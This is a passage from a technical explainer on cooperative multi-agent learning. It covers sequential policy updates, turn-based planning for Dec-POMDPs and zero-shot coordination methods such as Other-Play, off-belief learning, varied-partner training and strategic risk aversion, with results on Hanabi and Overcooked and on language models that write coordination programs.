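Simultaneous updates can also undo each other. In the matching game, one large gradient step moved the agents' probabilities of playing A from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0 and 0.7. If agent 1 instead updates first, it moves to 0. Agent 2 then calculates its gradient against this new policy and also moves to 0, so both always play B and earn 10.

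HATRPO, which Jakub Kuba and colleagues published in 2022, applies this idea to neural networks. The agents still act simultaneously, but during training HATRPO updates them one at a time in random order, and each update takes into account the changes that earlier agents have just made. Because HATRPO limits the size of each change, Kuba and colleagues could prove that no round of updates lowers the team's expected return if the calculations are exact.

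Updating agents one at a time prevents them from working against each other's latest changes, but whatever the order, they can still get stuck at a poor equilibrium, such as both playing B in the climbing game. If they start at the even mixture in the choose-differently game, exact updates also leave them there, since the first agent has no reason to move. But if a noisy update raises the first agent's probability of playing A to 0.51, the second has a reason to play A less often.

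The multi-agent transformer, which Muning Wen and colleagues introduced in 2022, has agents choose their actions in order. One part of the network reads all agents' observations, and another produces their actions one at a time, using the actions already chosen as input. In the choose-differently game, the second agent can choose the opposite of the first and always earn 1, even though both use the same network. But the agents have to share their observations and current actions, or let a central computer choose for them, so they no longer choose simultaneously in the sense used here.

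### Planning simultaneous moves one agent at a time

A planner that knows the rules of a common-payoff game can plan for one agent at a time without revealing any agent's choice to the others. In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) proved that this method can still find the best joint outcome, even if each agent has private observations.

At each step, the planner chooses a decision rule for each agent, which assigns an action to every private history the agent might have. A foraging agent's rule might be "move left if you have seen an item there, and otherwise wait". The proof has three parts:

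1. Choosing the best combination of rules is equivalent to choosing one rule at a time, provided the planner evaluates each choice on the assumption that it will choose the remaining rules as well as possible.
2. The planner can therefore replace a game with n agents by one in which each step consists of n turns. The state records the actions chosen so far, and no agent receives a reward or an observation until the last turn is over.
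3. Since nobody learns anything between turns, each agent has the same private history as in the original game. Every plan for the turn-based game is therefore also a plan for the simultaneous game, with the same return.

In the climbing game, the planner values agent 1's actions at 11, 7 and 6, because it will choose agent 2's action next. An optimistic learner uses the same values, but only by assuming that its partner will cooperate. Because the planner chooses both actions, it also avoids the poor equilibrium where agents that update in turn can get stuck.

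Planning one agent at a time greatly reduces the work at each step. In a standard test called the tiger problem, each agent has three actions and two observations. After two steps, an agent could have any of (3 × 2)² = 36 private histories, so it has 3³⁶ possible decision rules. Two agents together have 3⁷², or about 2 × 10³⁴, possible pairs of rules.

A planner that chooses for one agent at a time can pick the best action for each history separately. For each of the linear functions it uses to estimate future returns, it compares 36 × 3 = 108 options. Peralez and colleagues describe this as a reduction from double exponential to polynomial complexity, but the complexity is polynomial in the size of the planner's records, which still grow exponentially with the number of steps. With n agents, the plan also has n times as many turns, and finding an optimal plan is still extremely hard in the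 worst case.

Peralez and colleagues tested two versions of the same learning algorithm. One chose the agents' rules one at a time, and the other chose them all at once with a commercial optimisation program. Each run had one hour on a single processor core, and they reported the best of three runs.

| Problem | Agents | Steps | One agent at a time | All agents at once | Independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
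| Tiger | 2 | 40 | 67.1 | 67.1 | −50.7 |
| Box pushing | 2 | 100 | 2,366 | 1,895 | 560 |
| Tiger | 5 | 10 | 2.4 | Out of time | −131.9 |
| Recycling robots | 7 | 10 | 185.5 | Out of time | 91.1 |

Both versions found equally good plans in many of the smaller problems, so handling one agent at a time helped mainly when there were more agents or more steps. The comparison with independent Q-learning is less direct because the planning algorithm knew the rules of each problem.

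Even the faster version didn't always find the best plan within an hour. In the tiger problem, agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and then decide which door to open. With five agents, the best four-step plan the algorithm found earned 3.84. Following that plan twice should earn about 7.7 over eight steps, but the best eight-step plan it found earned −5.43. The theorem guarantees that the turn-based game contains an optimal plan for the original game, but not that the algorithm will find it.

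## Cooperating with partners who trained separately

A team that has reached an optimal equilibrium can still fail as soon as a separately trained agent replaces one of its members. When many pairs of independent learners train from scratch on the matching game, about half the pairs settle on A and half on B, as Claus and Boutilier found, and every pair ends up earning 10. If two agents from different, randomly chosen pairs then play together, they earn 10 if their original pairs settled on the same action and 0 otherwise. They average 5, the same as untrained agents choosing at random.

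Each pair has learned a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only if all agents adopt it. An agent's self-play score is its score with the partners it trained with, and its cross-play score is its score with agents from other training runs. The convergence theorems for common-payoff games apply only to self-play. More training doesn't help with cross-play, because nothing in the payoff table favours A over B.

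### What an agent may assume about a stranger

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes several firms whose self-driving cars must interact in new traffic situations. The firms can't agree on policies in advance, but they can agree on a learning rule. In zero-shot coordination, each designer runs the learning rule separately, and the resulting agents then meet with no time to update their policies. An agent can assume that its partner also trained to work with unfamiliar agents.

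Ad hoc teamwork drops that assumption. The partner may be any agent, including one built only for its own team, and the newcomer usually has some time to learn how it behaves, as when a robot joins an existing football team. Researchers don't always distinguish ad hoc teamwork from zero-shot coordination, and many use the second term for experiments with human partners, although people do not follow an agreed learning rule.

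The formal definition of zero-shot coordination also gives actions no shared names, so agents can use only the structure of the game. With labels, two friends who lose each other in New York might both go to a famous landmark, and two people playing the matching game might both choose A because it comes first in the alphabet. Without them, the best strangers can do in one round of the matching game is 5.

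### Training with relabelled partners

Strangers can do better if the game offers an option that doesn't depend on a convention. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give this example:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
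| **Agent 1 plays C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pairs that train together can earn 2 by settling on A or B. In cross-play, where agents are paired with partners who trained separately, these agents earn 2 or −2 with equal probability, an average of 0. Agents that play C always earn 1.

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, leads agents to C in three steps:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling states and actions that leave the game unchanged. Here, the only one is to swap A and B for both agents.
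2. In each training episode, each agent receives a randomly chosen relabelling. An agent that chooses "A" may therefore play B in the actual game.
3. The agents learn as usual to maximise their shared reward.

A policy that always chooses A now earns 0 on average, because the partner's A turns into B half the time. C is unaffected and earns 1. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better than to use it too.

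Other-Play was tested on Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The team earns up to 25 points by playing cards of each colour in order, and players can give a limited number of hints about which of a partner's cards have a certain colour or number. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffled their labels during training. Agents trained with SAD, a leading self-play method at the time, averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one case, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner understood "play your second card". Other-Play raised the average score with agents from other runs to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also had to predict which of their own cards were playable.

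Twenty members of a board game club then averaged 15.75 points playing with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Other-Play works only if the designer knows the symmetries, and it doesn't prevent every arbitrary convention. One of the Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't disturb this convention, but a partner that trained separately wouldn't understand it.

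### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to know the symmetries. Its example is a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a light, give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10, but Bob can also decline to guess and receive 0.5. In self-play, the agents agree on what the light means and earn 10, but in cross-play half of the pairs disagree and lose 10.

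Off-belief learning trains an agent to act as well as possible on the assumptions that all past actions came from a fixed policy, usually a random one, and that all future actions will come from the policy it is now learning. If Alice had used the light at random, Bob would learn nothing from it. He would expect 0 from guessing, so he would decline. A signal is therefore worth 0.5 to the team, while ending the game is worth 1 and showing Bob the animal is worth 10 − 5 = 5. So Alice shows him the animal, and this works with any Bob trained in the same way. A level-1 agent of the kind described earlier would end the game, because it would expect Bob to guess at random even after seeing the animal.

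The designer can repeat the process, using the first policy in place of the random one. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) says that first-level agents interpret past actions only by their literal content, while agents at later levels can infer more from them. In Hanabi, first-level agents averaged 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, so agents can score almost 21 points without conventions. Fourth-level agents averaged 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play. When paired with a bot that imitated human players, they averaged 16.76, compared with 8.55 for Other-Play.

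The method's main theorem, that separate training runs arrive at the same policy, applies only if agents take turns. One round of the matching game has no past actions to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either A or B. Hu and colleagues suggest putting the simultaneous choices in an arbitrary order and hiding each from the agents that choose later. The second agent then assumes that the first chose at random.

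This makes the result unique, but not necessarily good. In the matching game, the second agent expects 5 from both actions, so it chooses at random and the team earns 5. In the climbing game, if agent 2 comes second, it plays C, which has the best average payoff against a random partner. Agent 1 responds with C, and they earn 5. If agent 1 comes second, it plays C, agent 2 responds with B, and they earn 6. In either order, they earn less than the 11 they would get if both played A.

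Forkel and colleagues found a simpler way to make training runs agree, by giving agents a large bonus for acting randomly during training. They proved that with a large enough bonus, idealised policy-gradient training always ends at the same policy, which treats symmetrical actions alike. After training, each agent always takes its most probable action. In two-player Hanabi, raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score barely changed.

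The same randomness can also make good plans look too risky. If showing Bob the animal reduces the reward by 8, the best plan without a convention is worth 10 − 8 = 2. Forkel and colleagues found that a bonus large enough to make the runs agree also made Bob too unreliable for this plan to be worthwhile in training, so Alice learned to take the reward of 1 instead.

### Training with a varied population

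A third approach trains an agent with many different partners. In Fictitious Co-Play, as *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes it, the partners are self-play agents from separate runs, including copies saved early in training, when they were less skilled. The agent learns the policy with the highest average reward across these partners.

In the matching game, training with a population split evenly between A and B doesn't help if the game lasts a single round, because both actions earn 5. If it lasts many rounds, this training teaches the agent to find out which partner it has. A population can also lack behaviour that the agent will meet in new partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup in a small kitchen. Onion soup takes fewer moves,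 so every self-play partner makes it. When a person who prefers tomatoes tries to make tomato soup, an agent trained with these partners spoils it by adding onions.

Overcooked became a standard test with *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), which showed that self-play agents did well together but much worse when paired with a model of human play. The pattern with real people was similar but weaker. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this failure came from conventions. They also trained agents by starting self-play from situations collected when agents from different training runs played together.

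| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play with varied starting situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The last column shows that unfamiliar situations caused most of the problem. A partner that put a plate in an unusual place could leave an agent in a situation it had never seen, even if their plans were compatible. Gessler and colleagues therefore built new kitchens that hide information from the agents, so they have to interpret each other's behaviour.

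Several studies have tested varied training with people in the original game. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that, with 25 participants, only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions scored higher with them than an expert human partner did. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people each played with six kinds of agent, and the one trained with varied partners in varied kitchens coordinated best. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) create variety by blocking some of the game's states during training, and they also report good results with people.

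### Language models that write policies

The best current results come from language models that write a policy as a program. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked each model to write a program that would work with independently written partners. The model had the rules of the game and up to two hours to write the program, test it in self-play, and revise it. Each model did this six times without access to its other attempts, and the finished programs played without help from the model.

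The table shows cross-play scores in three of Gessler and colleagues' new kitchens. In the first, only one cook sees the recipe and the other has to infer it. The second is a kitchen version of the cat-and-dog game. In the third, the agents can succeed only by forming a convention during play.

| Method | Inferring the recipe | Communicating | Forming a convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 36 | −55 | −81 |
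| Other-Play | 47 | 4 | −3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 1 | 46 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 191 | 137 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 196 | 134 | 172 |

Programs written by different models also worked together, though weaker models did less well. However, when Chirra and colleagues asked only for a high self-play score, the more capable models showed a larger gap between self-play and cross-play.

The comparison isn't quite even, because language models were trained on a lot of text about cooking and games, while the other methods start with no knowledge. Memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the benchmark's six kitchens and the programs also did well in two newly designed ones. But general knowledge can make the same plan seem obvious to two separate authors, as the landmark in New York does. The formal definition of zero-shot coordination excludes such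 help, although people rely on it all the time.

In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues used two kinds of bot as substitutes for people. One kind had trained on records of human games, and the other followed written conventions that human players use.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the bot that follows written conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High randomness bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
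| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The first row shows that a high cross-play score isn't enough, since those agents are almost perfectly compatible with each other but not with human-like partners. The network in the last row learned by self-play, with an extra reward for choosing the same actions as a program that followed the written conventions. It combined those conventions with the network's skill, and scored higher with the convention-following bot than that bot did with a copy of itself (21.05).

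### Joint attention as a shared signal

Other-Play removes arbitrary choices but doesn't tell agents which of several identical options to choose. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, add a signal that strangers can use during play. People often settle such choices by looking at an object and checking whether their partner is looking at it too. In their method, MATE, each agent's neural network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the scene. Training has three components:

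1. Each agent receives its partner's attention map from the previous step.
2. An additional training objective rewards an agent for attending to the objects that its partner will attend to next, so the agents don't agree on an empty patch of background.
3. Other-Play relabels the scene separately for each agent, so they can't rely on a fixed colour or position.

In the simplest test, two agents had to pick the same card out of five. They had seven steps to look and point before choosing simultaneously. Over 48 training runs, ordinary self-play agents always matched their training partners but matched separately trained partners at the chance rate of 20%. Other-Play agents were at chance with both. MATE agents matched their training partners 87% of the time and separately trained partners 82%. Removing any of MATE's three components reduced matching with separately trained partners to chance.

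The gains were smaller in more complex tasks. In a version of foraging where two agents had to collect each apple together, MATE scored 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.229 for self-play. In the kitchen where one cook has to infer the recipe, it scored 132, compared with 117 for Other-Play and 125 for a high randomness bonus. MATE's lead over these two methods is uncertain because their scores varied so much between runs. The two cooks' fields of view overlapped only about two-thirds of the time, which limited how often the signal could help.

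MATE partly changes the problem, because an agent sees something about its partner's intentions before acting. But the partner has to share a compatible attention map, which a person or an agent of another design might not do. Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with AI partners.

### Strategic risk aversion

An agent can also protect itself by preparing for a partner that does worse than expected. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, replace an agent's expected reward with

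lowest value over p of [ U(p) + (1/τ) × KL(p, q) ]

Here q is the partner's actual policy, p is a policy the partner might follow instead, and U(p) is what the agent would then earn. KL measures how far p is from q, so unlikely deviations count for less. A larger τ makes the agent more cautious. For a single action, the formula is equal to

−(1/τ) × log [ average of e^(−τ × payoff) ]

This is the risk-seeking value from the previous section with the sign of κ reversed.

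Qu and colleagues study games with a shared reward and a private cost of effort. Suppose two agents both receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. If the partner works 95% of the time, an ordinary agent expects 0.95 from doing nothing and 0.6 from working, so it does nothing. A cautious agent with τ = 5 values doing nothing at only about 0.58, so it works. If two ordinary agents that had each learned to rely on a hard-working partner were paired, neither would work and both would earn nothing. Two cautious agents would both work and earn 0.6 each.

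Caution can even improve results within a team. In another example, two robots push an object towards a target one unit away, and each is penalized for its own effort. Without caution, each pushes with an average force of ⅓, because it counts only the benefit to itself. With moderate caution, each allows for the chance that the other will push less and raises its force to 0.4, which is the best level for the two robots together, but more caution than that makes them push too hard.

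The training algorithm, SRPO, pairs each agent with an adversary that tries to lower the agent's reward but is penalized for departing from the real partner's policy. In a simplified Overcooked with a small penalty for every move, all 30 ordinary training runs ended with one agent leaving the work to the other. SRPO agents shared the work and scored about as well with partners they had not trained with as with their training partners. Fictitious Co-Play did poorly because its partner population came from self-play, so the agent again learned to leave the work to others.

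Qu and colleagues also trained pairs of small language models to solve mathematics problems by debating. When they paired models of different sizes that had trained separately, SRPO raised the share of problems that both answered correctly by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. They trained each model only once per method, so this result is weaker evidence than the 30 runs in Overcooked. SRPO takes about twice as long to train, and in a chasing game it slightly lowered scores with familiar partners.

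### Caution and optimism

Caution can lead a team away from its best outcome because it gives penalties more weight. Optimistic learning rules give them less, which helps agents reach the payoff of 11 in the climbing game. With τ = 0.2 and a random partner, the cautious formula values agent 1's action A at −24.5 and action C at 2.9, so it makes relative overgeneralisation worse.

But optimism can also work between strangers. The climbing game has only one best joint action, so two separately trained optimists would both find it. They would do badly in Forkel and colleagues' game, because A and B are equally good and the agents might choose differently. An agent should therefore be cautious about choices that a stranger can't predict, but still expect its partner to recognise an outcome that is clearly best. Other-Play does roughly this, since it penalises only choices between symmetrical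 options. But it doesn't make agents explore optimistically, so they can still get stuck with a payoff below 11 in the climbing game.

If a partner is sometimes incompetent, how cautious an agent should be depends on how likely the partner is to be incompetent. In Forkel and colleagues' game, an agent that believes its partner will play A with probability q, and otherwise B, expects a payoff of 4q − 2 from playing A and 1 from playing C, so it should play A only if q is above 75%.

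### When the first move already matters

An agent could try to learn its partner's convention during play. Suppose two agents that trained separately play the matching game many times. If each repeats its action after a match and chooses at random after a mismatch, they mismatch once on average before they settle. They therefore lose 10 points on average, which leaves 9.9 per round over 100 rounds, compared with 5 if they play only one round.

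Adapting also requires some agreement about who adapts. If both agents copy each other's last action after a mismatch, they swap A and B forever and earn nothing. Copying works with a partner that never changes, but an agent doesn't know in advance whether its partner will change. The random rule works even when both agents use it.

Some games let an agent communicate a convention before a mistake does much harm. In Forkel and colleagues' game, if one agent plays A while the other plays C, they still earn 1, and both can play A in the next round for 2. In the card game, agents can use the seven steps before the choice to communicate a convention. Mistakes are more harmful in Hanabi, where a team that misunderstands a hint may lose one of its three lives.

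Recent methods make this kind of inference faster. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains an agent with a population of partners and has it adapt to the intentions it infers. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the location and tendencies of a partner that is out of sight.

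An agent cannot infer anything about a particular partner until that partner has acted, so it has to base its first move on what it knows about the population the partner comes from. If 80% of potential partners play A in the matching game, playing A earns 8 on average.

Chirra and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.1's programs in a kitchen where agents had to form a convention during play. The programs scored 172 with programs from other runs and 174 with copies of themselves, so adapting to other partners barely lowered their scores. In Hanabi, telling the model in advance which conventions a bot followed raised its score with that bot from 14.87 to 20.25.
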